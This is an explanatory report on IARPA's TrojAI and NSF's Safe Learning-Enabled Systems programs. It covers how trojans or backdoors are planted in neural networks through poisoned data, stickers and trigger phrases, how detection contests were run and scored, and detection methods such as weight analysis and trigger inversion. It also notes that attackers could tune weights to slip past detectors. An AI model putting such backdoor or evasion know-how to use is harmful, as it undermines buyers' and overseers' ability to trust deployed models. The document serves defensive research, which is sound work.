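# US federal research on hidden behavior in AI models: IARPA's TrojAI and NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

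## The two programs and the terms needed to follow them

A machine-learning model can do well on every test its buyer runs and still misbehave in use. Two US federal programs, TrojAI and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), have funded research on this problem. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, short for "Trojans in Artificial Intelligence", in 2019 and published its final report in January 2026. TrojAI paid for software that examines a finished model and estimates whether someone has planted a hidden behavior in it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research and education, opened SLES in 2023 with two philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. SLES paid for research on how to show with evidence that a system with machine-learned parts is safe.

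### How a model can pass its tests and still hide a behavior

The models in TrojAI are neural networks. A neural network consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed method for combining them with an input to produce an output. During training, software shows the network many labeled examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match the labels. Developers don't write the rules that the network ends up following, and they can't simply read them off the weights, which number in the billions in a large language model. So they usually check a model by running it on examples kept out of training and counting how many it gets right.

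That check covers only the kinds of input in the test set. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives the example of a classifier that sorts people into soldiers and civilians by whether they wear fatigues. Suppose an adversary adds pictures of soldiers wearing a particular military patch to the training data and labels them "civilian". The network learns both the ordinary rule and the exception. The buyer tests it on photographs without the patch, finds high accuracy and deploys it. The network then classifies anyone wearing the patch as a civilian.

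The planted behavior is called a trojan, or backdoor, and the patch is its trigger, the input feature that activates it. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), a call for proposals issued in partnership with IARPA, gives a similar example with traffic signs. An attacker adds a few training images of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labeled "speed limit sign". A car that relies on the resulting model will run a stop sign that has a sticky note on it. The attacker wants a trigger that they can produce at will but that is rare in normal operation, so that neither the test set nor everyday use activates the trojan. Without the trigger, the model should behave normally. If the attacker achieves all this, the model's test score will look just like a clean model's.

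The attacker may not need much access. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, TrojAI's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), cites attacks that worked with as little as 0.005 percent of the training data poisoned, or one example in 20,000. The Army Research Office also lists attacks that change the weights directly and attacks that use specially crafted examples with correct labels. A trojan can survive transfer learning, the common practice of taking a published model and retraining it a little for a new task, so a buyer who retrains a model on their own clean data may still inherit a trojan.

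Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behavior. If 200 test photographs show soldiers wearing the patch and the model labels the soldiers as civilians in 190 of them, the ASR is 95 percent. Measuring ASR requires knowing the trigger. TrojAI's evaluators knew it because they had planted the trojans themselves, but a buyer with a suspect model would not.

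### Planted behavior and accidental behavior

Training can also produce something much like a trojan when no adversary is involved. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds because its training pictures mostly showed cows on grass. Anyone who notices the shortcut can exploit it. Such a weakness is usually called a natural trojan, though some of TrojAI's evaluators preferred "natural vulnerability" because they thought "trojan" implied an intent to manipulate the model. A related problem is the adversarial example, an input that someone crafts after training to make an untampered model fail. The crafting may only add faint static that a person would not see.

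A detector can't observe anyone's intentions, so when it finds a small image patch that flips a model's answer, the patch may be a trigger that somebody trained in or an adversarial example that the search happened to find. In 2019, the Army Research Office expected such "endogenous errors" to show up as false alarms. They did, and Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the program.

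At least at the start, TrojAI targeted deliberate attacks and treated accidental flaws mostly as a nuisance. The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the solicitation that opened the program, excludes research on securing systems against adversaries. Its examples of bad behavior are failures that need no attacker, such as "competently achieving unintended objectives", where a system is good at pursuing a goal that its developers did not mean to give it. The cause of a failure might matter little to a hospital or an army harmed by a model, but it determined which program a researcher could apply to for funding.

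### Black-box testing, inspection and interpretability

Black-box testing means giving a model inputs and looking at its outputs, without looking inside. Finding trojans this way is difficult because the tester doesn't know which inputs to try. For example, evaluators planted the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" in language models. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word phrases. A tester who tried a thousand every second would need more than 800 years to try them all on one model, inserted in a single sentence. The Army Research Office ruled out this kind of brute-force search and planned to make the space of possible triggers too large for it, but it allowed searches that use clues from the model's behavior to narrow the possibilities.

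The alternative is to inspect the model's internals, which requires what engineers call white-box access. TrojAI's performers, the research teams that IARPA paid, got the weights, the network's architecture and the source code, roughly what a customer who had bought or commissioned the model might have. A detector can compute simple statistics of the weights, such as their average and spread, and learn from labeled examples which patterns tend to go with trojans. It may then flag a model correctly even though nobody knows what the trojan does or what sets it off.

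Interpretability research has the more ambitious goal of explaining in human terms what a model's internals compute. Reese and colleagues survey several techniques. One tracks which earlier words a language model draws on as it produces the next one. In another, researchers train a small classifier on the model's internal states to find out whether they encode a given property. Researchers can also change an internal state partway through a computation and see whether the answer changes.

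Neither program was mainly an interpretability program. TrojAI's detectors had to run unattended, which ruled out methods where a person reads an explanation and then judges the model, though visualization tools could help developers build a detector. The National Science Foundation was more open to interpretability, saying that safety "may further require", in some instances, new ways of interpreting a model's internal logic to find behavior that black-box testing alone would miss.

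### Scoring a detector

A TrojAI detector takes a model and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the model contains a trojan. After an early period with a different score, the program judged detectors mainly by ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of trojaned models a detector catches against the share of clean models it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm changes. The area under the curve is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

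For example, a detector might score three clean models 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and three trojaned models 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. Pairing each trojaned model with each clean one gives nine pairs.

| | Clean, 0.10 | Clean, 0.30 | Clean, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trojaned, 0.40** | right order | right order | wrong order |
| **Trojaned, 0.70** | right order | right order | right order |
| **Trojaned, 0.90** | right order | right order | right order |

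Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tied pair would count as half. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5 on average, and one that ranks every trojaned model above every clean one scores 1.0.

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the detector halved all six scores, its ROC-AUC would still be 0.89, but a user who raised the alarm at 0.5 would miss all three trojans. ROC-AUC also doesn't reflect how common trojans are. About half of the 19,264 models that TrojAI's evaluators built contained one, and the share among models in actual use is presumably far lower. If it were 2 percent, a mix that the Army Research Office had in mind for the harder stages, a detector that caught 90 percent of trojaned models and wrongly flagged 10 percent of clean ones would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones among 1,000 models. A high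 ROC-AUC is therefore good evidence that a method detects a real signal, but weaker evidence that a buyer could act on a single alarm.

### How each agency buys research

IARPA often chooses research through broad agency announcements, according to *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program*, an Intelligence Community News notice about a companion program. These announcements describe a problem and leave room for a wide range of solutions. A program manager at the agency oversees the work; Jeff Alstott held that role when TrojAI launched. Applicants to TrojAI first sent short concept papers, which a government panel ranked, and only the highest-ranked applicants could submit full proposals.

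The winners submitted their software to a separate test and evaluation team, which ran it on models the winners had never seen. IARPA lists four partners for this work: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. The announcement also set a passing mark: at each stage, the winners were to close half the distance between random guessing and a perfect score.

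NSF works differently. "We don't have in-house researchers that are doing this work," Michael Littman of NSF said in GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. The agency gives grants instead. It publishes a solicitation that sets a theme and some limits, and researchers propose their own questions within them. An NSF program officer reviews each proposal, usually with three to ten outside experts, and weighs its intellectual merit and likely benefit to society. SLES also required applicants to define what they meant by safety and to include a plan for validating the results. The first awards totaled $10.9 million, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*.

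Who chose the question and the test matters more for reading the two programs' results than whether the funding was a contract or a grant. TrojAI's teams worked on the same models, so anyone can compare their scores. SLES grantees each work on a problem of their own, and no common measure ranks one project's findings against another's. In law, a procurement contract buys something for the government's own use, while a grant supports a public purpose and the agency mostly stays out of the work. For TrojAI, the Army Research Office allowed contracts, grants and cooperative agreements, which are grants with substantial government involvement.

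### The national strategy

The White House also has a strategic plan for AI research that might seem to be the basis for both programs. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, issued *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* in October 2016. The 2019 update added an eighth strategy, and the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) added a ninth. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, observes in its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the plan has always reflected the priorities of the administration in office.

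*The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) gives agencies less direction than its name suggests. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, wrote in his introductory letter that the plan "does not define specific research agendas for Federal agency investments" but gives "an expectation for the overall portfolio". The 2016 edition had the same limit. A program can therefore match the plan closely without having come from it, and a shared theme such as "safety" is poor evidence of where an agency got an idea. Dates, and what the people who set up the programs wrote at the time, are better evidence.

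The table compares the programs, using terms from the two calls for proposals, IARPA's program page and the final report by Reese and colleagues.

| | TrojAI | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | Proposers' day February 26, 2019; call for proposals May 2, 2019; work from 2020; extension in 2022; final report January 23, 2026 | Solicitation February 27, 2023; proposal deadlines May 26, 2023 and January 16, 2024; solicitation now archived |
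| **Funder** | IARPA, in partnership with the Army Research Office | NSF, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
| **Legal form** | Contracts, grants or cooperative agreements | Standard grants |
| **Money** | No fixed sum in the call, which planned for 8–10 senior researchers at a fifth of their time and 16–20 graduate students or postdocs a year | $20 million planned over fiscal years 2023 and 2024, at up to $1.5 million a project; first awards $10.9 million |
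| **Recipients** | Four prime performers: ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International | US universities and nonprofit research organizations; about nine awards a year planned |
| **Stated aim** | Software that detects trojans quickly, accurately and robustly before anyone deploys the model | Foundational research toward learning-enabled systems that are safe with a high level of confidence |

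## 2016–2019: how TrojAI began and what federal AI strategy said then

### Two attacks that made the threat concrete

In August 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University published *BadNets*. They had trained a network to recognize US traffic signs, using some pictures of stop signs that had a small sticker on them and were labeled as speed limit signs. The trained network handled ordinary signs well but took a stop sign with the sticker for a speed limit sign. It made the same mistake with a real stop sign near their office after they put a yellow sticky note on it. When they retrained a trojaned network to recognize Swedish signs, the trojan partly survived, and the trigger reduced the network's accuracy by 25 percent on average.

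Researchers already knew that an attacker could make a model worse overall by corrupting its training data. *BadNets* described an attack that did specific damage, which the attacker could switch on at will. The attack required control over the model's training or its training data.

Yingqi Liu, Xiangyu Zhang and colleagues at Purdue University removed that requirement in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, which they released in 2017 and presented at a security conference in 2018. Their attacker has only a copy of the finished model. The attacker picks a few of the network's internal units and searches for a small image pattern, the trigger, that makes them respond strongly. The attacker then uses the model to generate substitutes for the original training data. Briefly retraining the model on these inputs, with and without the trigger, teaches it to give the attacker's chosen answer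 when the trigger appears. A buyer could therefore receive a trojaned model even if nobody had tampered with its original training data. Reese and colleagues list Zhang and a coauthor, Shiqing Ma, among the performers who later worked on TrojAI.

### The 2016 plan on safety and security

The National Science and Technology Council published the first national AI strategic plan ten months before *BadNets*. Its Strategy 4, "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems", takes up about three pages and gives four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe, none of which involves an attacker. The systems work in surroundings too complex to test exhaustively, some keep learning after deployment, programmers may fail to turn their goals into correct instructions, and users affect how well a system performs.

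The 2016 plan discusses attackers in one later paragraph, where the council names "adversarial machine learning" as a key research area and describes it as the study of how far someone can compromise an AI system. The three methods it lists are "contaminating" the training data, modifying algorithms, and subtly changing an object so that the system fails to identify it, as when someone wears a prosthetic to fool facial recognition. The plan mentions poisoned training data only as an item in this list, and Strategy 4 doesn't use the words "backdoor" or "trojan" or describe a model that behaves normally until it meets a trigger.

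Strategy 4 also says little about inspecting a model's internals for hidden behavior. The council calls deep learning opaque and asks for systems "intrinsically capable of explaining the reasons for their results to users", giving the example of a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis. Such an explanation covers one result at a time, and a trojaned model produces no odd results to explain until its input contains the trigger. A passage on software that may one day rewrite itself comes somewhat closer to TrojAI's purpose. There, the council asks for monitoring that checks whether a system's behavior still fits its designers' original goals.

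The plan's Strategy 6, on standards and benchmarks, is closer to TrojAI's method than Strategy 4 is, though not to its subject. The council praises NIST's face recognition tests as a model for AI benchmarking. In these tests, NIST hands out datasets, poses challenge problems and tests the entries on data that the entrants haven't seen. TrojAI later worked in much the same way, with NIST as one of its evaluators. But this line of tests goes back to 1993, so IARPA is unlikely to have needed the plan to learn about it.

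Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, and Lynne Parker, a division director at NSF, co-chaired the task force that wrote the plan. Their agencies later started TrojAI and SLES, respectively. The council also cites IARPA's request for information on new training datasets as an example of work already under way. IARPA could evidently influence the plan as well as be influenced by it.

### From draft to call for proposals

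TrojAI's public history begins in December 2018, when IARPA posted a draft announcement and asked industry for comments. The dates below come from agency documents and from notices published at the time, mainly Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks industry input on TrojAI BAA* (2018) and *IARPA announces Proposers' Day for SAILS, TrojAI* (2019).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | First national strategic plan |
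| August 2017 | *BadNets* |
| August–September 2018 | The administration orders an update of the plan and asks the public for comments |
| December 7, 2018 | IARPA posts the draft TrojAI announcement, with comments due January 4 |
| December 11, 2018 | IARPA posts an announcement for SAILS, a companion program, with feedback due January 31 |
| January 25, 2019 | IARPA invites researchers to a joint proposers' day for the two programs |
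| February 11, 2019 | President Trump signs Executive Order 13859 on AI |
| February 26, 2019 | Proposers' day |
| May 2, 2019 | The Army Research Office issues the final TrojAI call |
| June 21, 2019 | Update of the national strategic plan |
| July 25, 2019 | Full TrojAI proposals due |
| November 2019 | Federal progress report on AI research |

The sources conflict on whether IARPA announced the program before or after the executive order. Reese and colleagues write that IARPA first announced it to potential performers at the proposers' day, 15 days after the order. But the December draft was public, and the press covered it within days. FedScoop's *Intelligence agency wants software to thwart AI trojan attacks* quotes from the draft, although it says IARPA issued it on a Saturday and December 7 was a Friday. An item from Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems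 from Tampering* (2019), which IARPA carried on its own website in April 2019, also dates the original announcement to December. The draft therefore preceded the order by about nine weeks.

SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems) dealt with a different weakness, which is that a model can leak information about its training data. Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019) quotes IARPA on three attacks that recent research had demonstrated. An attacker may reconstruct training data from a model's outputs alone, learn the statistical make-up of the training set, or find out whether a particular example was in it. If the training set consists of hospital patients' records, the last attack could reveal that a person was treated there. SAILS was to produce models that withstand such attacks.

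The sources also differ on the timing of SAILS. In April 2019 IARPA's director, Stacey Dixon, described a second program to protect people whose faces had served as training data. Federal News Network's *IARPA working on ways to protect AI training data from malicious tampering* (2019) reports that the program's draft announcement was still to come. This sounds like SAILS, but Military & Aerospace Electronics' *IARPA seeks to apply trusted computing to artificial intelligence* (2018) reports that IARPA had begun releasing details of SAILS for comment in December 2018. Dixon or the reporter may have confused the draft with the final call. The discrepancy doesn't affect the dates for TrojAI.

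### Why IARPA wanted the program

In the May call, the U.S. Army Research Office justifies TrojAI by arguing that users can't rely on securing the training data, cleaning it, or protecting the finished model from tampering. Modern datasets may hold a billion examples collected from crowds of contributors, too many for anyone to check. Many developers start from a published model that someone else trained. Others buy from a vendor who may be malicious, compromised or careless, and an attacker could alter the model while the vendor stores or ships it. Because the user can't secure every step, the office chose to start with the last one, when the user has the complete model and must decide whether to deploy it.

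The office excluded some methods for this reason. Performers could not examine the training data or training logs, because a user with a model from elsewhere might have neither. They also could not compare the suspect model with a known clean copy or rely on knowing how the attacker had inserted the trojan. The office ruled out inventing new attacks as well, though it reserved the right to test detectors against attacks published by others.

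The office then went through the existing defenses, all of them very recent, and explained why each fell short:

- *Looking for odd clusters in the training data.* A trojaned network tends to represent poisoned examples differently from clean ones, so a defender can pass the training set through the network and look for a group that stands apart. The defender needs the training set.
- *Checking a suspicious input.* Another method could tell whether a given input contained a trigger. The defender would have to come across such an input first, and by then the attack might be under way.
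- *Searching for the trigger.* A third method altered the pixels of valid images until the model's answer switched. It needed neither the training data nor a triggered input, so the office considered it relevant. But it had worked only on triggers at fixed positions in the image, such as a square in the lower left corner. A sticky note on a stop sign can turn up anywhere in a photograph, at an angle and in poor light.

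The papers cited for the first two methods date from November and December 2018, the latest appearing six days before IARPA posted its draft. So at least by the time of the final call, the people designing TrojAI were following the research month by month.

They also chose a less crowded problem. The office describes research on adversarial examples, inputs that make a model fail without anyone having tampered with it, as already "very active", and expected trojans to remain a threat even if that research succeeded. Dixon gave a similar reason at the April conference, where she discussed both IARPA programs. "These are certain areas that we hadn't seen too much research," Federal News Network quotes her as saying, "and so we will be starting programs." She also said that people would come to rely on AI much more and that IARPA wanted to mitigate vulnerabilities it already knew about. The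 article does not report her citing the national plan or the executive order as a reason, though the reporter mentions the order separately.

The call and IARPA's archived program page, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, both name Jeffrey Alstott, the program manager. The page describes the threat and lists three research areas: AI security, trojan detection and explainable AI. Explainable AI was also a theme of the 2016 plan, but it was a popular topic in machine learning by then, so the overlap is weak evidence of a link between the plan and TrojAI.

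The case for TrojAI hardly changed between the draft and the final call. FedScoop quotes the draft on datasets that are "impractical to clean or monitor", and the May version has the same sentence with a few words added. Both include the stop sign example. IARPA had posted the draft under its own solicitation number, but the Army Research Office issued the final version as a call for basic research. As legal authority, the office cited federal procurement rules and a standing statute that allows competitive selection of research proposals.

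### The executive order and the 2019 update

Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", launched the American AI Initiative. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the order's first directive was for federal agencies to prioritize AI research in their annual budgeting and planning. Other directives covered access to data and computing, technical standards, and worker training.

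The updated strategic plan followed in June. The council kept the 2016 text on adversarial machine learning almost word for word and added a new introduction. The council writes that people by then understood better how someone could make an AI system "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing". Its examples are adversarial examples, data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker works back from a model to its training data. The council also asks for new techniques to establish that a system does what it should "and no more". That could fairly describe the goal of trojan detection, and nothing in the 2016 version of Strategy 4 comes as close.

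A sidebar lists recent agency programs that support Strategy 4. It includes TrojAI and SAILS, and gives December 2018 as the date IARPA announced them. It also includes Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's counterpart to IARPA, announced in February 2019. The three programs roughly cover the council's list of wrong things, though the council doesn't draw this parallel. DARPA's program dealt with deceptive inputs, TrojAI with what a model has wrongly learned, and SAILS with what a model reveals. The programs were public months before the update, so it's at least as plausible that they influenced its wording as the reverse.

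NITRD, the federal office that coordinates networking and computing research, released a progress report in November 2019. The government's data catalog lists November 20 as the date NITRD last modified the file. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, counted 23 agencies in the report and quoted its claim that the activities it lists are "responsive to and well-aligned with" the national plan. The word "responsive" suggests that agencies acted because of the plan. NITRD's web page for the *2016–2019 Progress Report* names the 2019 update as the document guiding federal investment, but the council published that update only five months before the report, so it can't have guided decisions that agencies made in 2017 or 2018.

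### Did the plan cause the program?

Four questions help to judge whether a plan led to a program that a government credits to it, such as TrojAI. Did the plan come first? Do the program's founding documents cite it? Did the plan bring money or instructions? Is the program connected to the plan only because somebody listed it there afterwards?

The 2019 update can't have been TrojAI's origin, because IARPA's draft had been public for more than six months when the update appeared. The executive order also came after the draft, so it can't have been the reason for proposing the program. It could have influenced what happened next, since IARPA held the proposers' day after the order, and the final call and awards followed. The 2016 plan came two years before the draft, so it could have been the origin. But *BadNets* also came before the draft and was about the same problem.

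The U.S. Army Research Office does not mention the plan or the executive order in its description of the program or in the reference list that follows. All twelve references are technical: papers on attacks and defenses, a traffic sign dataset, a benchmark, and a file format. This is only weak evidence that the plan did not influence the program, because the office was writing for researchers, who had no need to know which White House document the program served. The list also omits *BadNets*, even though the office's example, a yellow square that turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign, is nearly identical to the one in that paper. If *BadNets* could influence the description so clearly without being cited, the plan could have had some influence too.

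The 2016 plan provided no funds, set no agency's research agenda, and did not direct IARPA to work on trojans. The National Science and Technology Council only recommended that agencies develop a joint framework for carrying out the plan, after which "funding programs may need to be established". The executive order did contain an instruction, but it was general enough to apply to any AI research, and it came after the draft.

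The listing is the only explicit link between TrojAI and the national strategy in these documents. The council wrote that agencies had "initiated efforts supporting Strategy 4" since 2016. That description would be accurate whether or not IARPA started TrojAI because of the plan, so the listing does little to show whether it did.

The plan may still have made TrojAI easier to approve. It named the contamination of training data as a research topic before anyone had demonstrated the stop sign attack. IARPA's director helped to write it, so the agency certainly knew what was in it. An official who wanted approval for a program on poisoned models could have cited it as a White House document that called the subject important. The council had also told the task force to give particular attention to work that industry was unlikely to pay for, and Dixon later justified TrojAI partly by the lack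 of research in its area. Other signals from the White House also preceded the draft. The 2019 update mentions the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and a memo on research priorities for the 2020 budget, all of which had stressed AI by the summer of 2018. The budget timing would fit, since the 2020 fiscal year began in October 2019 and TrojAI's teams started work in 2020.

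Most of this evidence fits the opposite account equally well, in which Matheny brought to the task force concerns that people at IARPA already had. It also doesn't explain why TrojAI took the form it did, since the 2016 plan could just as easily have justified a program on cleaning training data, facial recognition or self-monitoring software. The plan doesn't mention testing a finished model for a trigger that nobody has seen, whereas papers from 2017 and 2018 describe the attacks that motivate such testing. IARPA most likely took the problem from recent research and chose it because few others were working on it, while the plan provided at most a favorable setting. IARPA's internal approval papers, or a first-hand account from Alstott or Matheny of how the idea arose, could still show that the plan played a larger part.

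## 2019–2022: the detection contest and two ways of finding a trojan

### The teams

TrojAI's research teams started work in 2020. IARPA lists four prime performers: ARM, which designs computer chips; the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), a nonprofit research center in Berkeley; Peraton, a national security contractor; and SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California. Neither IARPA's program page nor its fact sheet, revised in November 2024, gives the value of their contracts.

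University groups did much of the research. The contest's leaderboard lists groups from Purdue, Rutgers and Indiana universities alongside Perspecta, a contractor that later became part of Peraton. It also lists the University of California, San Diego with ARM, and Stony Brook University with SRI.

Of the four evaluators, NIST ran the test server and the leaderboard. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, the abstract of an October 2020 talk by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, describes TrojAI as a collaboration between NIST, IARPA and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. It doesn't mention Sandia National Laboratories or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which may have joined later.

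### One submission from start to finish

A team entering Round 1 downloaded 1,000 image classifiers, each labeled clean or trojaned, and used them to develop a detector. It then packed the detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and the other software it needs, for which NIST supplied a template. The team uploaded the container to Google Drive and shared it with NIST's account.

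A program at NIST checked for new containers about every ten minutes. It copied each one to a virtual machine with one graphics card, disconnected the machine from the network, and ran the detector on the hidden test models. NIST computed the scores, posted them on the public leaderboard, and sent the detailed logs only to the team. The team could submit again roughly 12 hours later. A second server ran short trials on a few of the public models so that teams could catch software faults before the full test.

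The sealed container made the work harder for researchers, who often have to be on hand to keep their code running. NIST kept the hidden models rather than sending them out for teams to test because, as Reese and colleagues explain, people could otherwise have examined the models by hand. NIST was also running outsiders' programs on government computers, so it isolated every run and required each team to name a contact at an institution.

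Runs also had a time limit. Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, announced that teams would have 36 hours instead of 24 because there were more hidden models. The number had doubled from 144 to 288, so the time per model still fell from 10 minutes to 7.5. This mattered most for detectors that search for a trigger, because they can take hours on a single model.

A team that submits often enough can tune its detector to the hidden models by trial and error, so the evaluators checked for this with a third set, the holdout models. A later analysis examined how far the detectors had overfitted. NIST warns on its *Results* page that a leaderboard score applies only to the dataset behind it and does not "indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

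Anyone could enter, including teams without an IARPA contract. Reese and colleagues write that outside researchers were less involved than they had hoped, although researchers around the world used the published datasets.

### What the evaluators built

NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 datasets after a Round 0. Together they hold the program's 19,264 models and take up about 3.3 terabytes. The evaluators also had 28,235 unused models, which either missed the accuracy requirement or were surplus.

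Round 1, the first image round, had 1,000 public training models, 100 hidden test models and 100 holdout models. Round 5, the first text round, had 1,656 training models and 504 in each of the other sets. The evaluators then cut the number of training models to push teams toward detectors that didn't need many examples. Round 6 had only 48 training models and 480 hidden test models.

For the early image rounds, the evaluators made synthetic pictures. They placed a traffic sign in front of a street scene and trained a classifier to name the sign. The usual trigger was a colored polygon. Some triggers worked on every sign, but many worked only under certain conditions:

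- *A particular class.* The polygon might turn sign 2 into sign 3 and have no effect on any other sign. The evaluators put the same polygon on other signs and kept the correct labels, so the model had to learn the combination of polygon and sign.
- *A particular place or color.* A polygon might work only in the lower left part of the sign, or only if it was red.
- *A change to the whole picture.* Some triggers were photo filters, such as a sepia tone, which have no location to find.

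A single model could contain up to four triggers. In the text rounds, each trigger was a word or short phrase somewhere in the input. Some phrases were random combinations of words, which a reader might notice. Others were common idioms, which are harder to notice but may also appear by chance and set off the trojan.

The evaluators trained models from scratch whenever they could. Such training starts from random weights, so two models end up with very different weights even if they do the same job. Models that start from the same published model keep much more similar weights, which makes a trojan's effect on the weights easier to find.

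### Cross-entropy and the passing mark

At first, the leaderboard ranked teams by cross-entropy, which depends on how much probability the detector gave to the correct answer. If the detector gives a probability *p* that a model contains a trojan, its loss on that model is

−ln(*p*) if the model is trojaned, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean.

The score is the average loss over all hidden models, and lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. An output of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 if the model is trojaned. If the model is clean, the loss is 2.3 for an output of 0.9, 4.6 for 0.99, and infinite for exactly 1.

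The target was a loss below 0.3465, half that of constant guessing. It implemented the 2019 call's requirement that performers close half the distance between guessing and a perfect score. A detector that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.71 every time would barely meet it.

A detector could improve its score by being more cautious as well as by being more accurate. Suppose a detector judges 92 of 100 models correctly and always answers 0.99 or 0.01. Its eight mistakes bring the average loss to 0.38, and it fails. If its developers replace every 0.99 with 0.9 and every 0.01 with 0.1, the loss drops to 0.28 and it passes, although it makes the same eight mistakes. Teams soon learned to clip their probabilities this way, and Reese and colleagues write that they spent significant time on calibration.

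In Round 2, one entry from Indiana University had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, so it ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, almost nine times that of a detector that always answers 0.5. The leaderboard had displayed ROC-AUC since Round 1, and the program later made it the main measure because it depends only on the ranking. Teams then no longer had to calibrate their detectors, but the change also removed the incentive to produce probabilities that a buyer could rely on.

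### Weight analysis

Planting a trojan changes a model's weights, because some neurons (the network's small computing units) have to respond to the trigger. Weight analysis looks for traces of this change without running the model. It needs a collection of models already known to be clean or trojaned, such as a round's training set.

The first step is to turn each model into a list of features. ICSI computed statistics for each layer, including the smallest, largest and average weights, their spread, and how lopsided their distribution was. It also used singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. A method that Reese and colleagues call linear weight analysis starts from the individual weights instead.

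Individual weights are hard to compare between networks because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. For example, one network might have a layer of three neurons with incoming weights of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9. A second, otherwise identical network might have those weights in the order 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5, with the outgoing connections rearranged to match. The two networks give the same output for every input, but a program that compares these weights position by position finds that all three differ.

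Linear weight analysis can handle this by sorting the weights in each layer. Both lists then become −0.5, 0.2, 0.9. Sorting discards the information about which weight belonged to which neuron, but it makes networks with different orderings comparable. Averages and extremes are the same in any order, so they don't require sorting.

Next, the method reduces the number of features. A model may have millions of weights, while a round had at most 1,656 training models, so a classifier that used every weight could memorize the examples. The method first finds the 25 blocks of weights that best separate clean from trojaned training models. Within those blocks, it tests each weight on its own and keeps the 1,000 whose ROC-AUC is furthest from 0.5.

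Finally, a logistic regression combines the features *t*₁ to *t*₁₀₀₀ into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*t*₁ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀*t*₁₀₀₀))

Software fits the coefficients *w* and the constant *b* so that *p* is high for the trojaned training models and low for the clean ones. Judging a new model then takes one quick calculation. The researchers could also subtract a reference model's weights first, so that the features described how a model differed from the reference.

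Sorting greatly improved detection on models trained from scratch. On data from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate contest, it raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for classifiers of handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for classifiers of German traffic signs. The results for TrojAI's Round 11 conflict. When the researchers tested one network design at a time, sorting lowered ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one design and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. For the round as a whole, the reported score is 0.99 with or without sorting. The drop would make sense if the models shared a starting point, because their neurons would already be lined up and sorting would only discard information.

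Researchers at the University of California, San Diego found a trace of trojans that can be detected without training a detector on example models. A classifier's last layer has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger sends every kind of image to one class, that class has to respond to a much wider range of internal signals than the others, and positive weights pile up in its row. The researchers add up each row and test whether one sum stands out. If nine sums range from 2 to 4 and the tenth is 9, the gap to the nearest sum is 5 and the full range is 7, so the ratio is 0.71, which is large enough to be suspicious. A set of known models still helps in choosing the threshold, because normal variation differs between network designs. The finding applies to triggers that work on every class, so a trigger that affects only one kind of sign may leave no such trace.

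The main advantage of weight analysis is speed. However, it gives a buyer only a probability that the model has a trojan, without a trigger to confirm it. An attacker who knows which statistics the detector uses may also be able to adjust the weights to look normal. Trojans are harder to detect in large models, where many tiny changes can together produce one without any single change standing out.

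### Trigger inversion

A trigger is much better evidence for a buyer, who can put it on a picture and watch the model fail. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct one. Many later methods build on the approach in *Neural Cleanse* (Bolun Wang and colleagues, 2019), which Reese and colleagues count among the seminal papers on defenses.

*Neural Cleanse* needs the model and a small set of clean images. It describes a possible trigger by a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and a pattern *Δ*, which gives each pixel a color. Stamping the trigger on an image *x* produces

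*x′* = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *Δ*.

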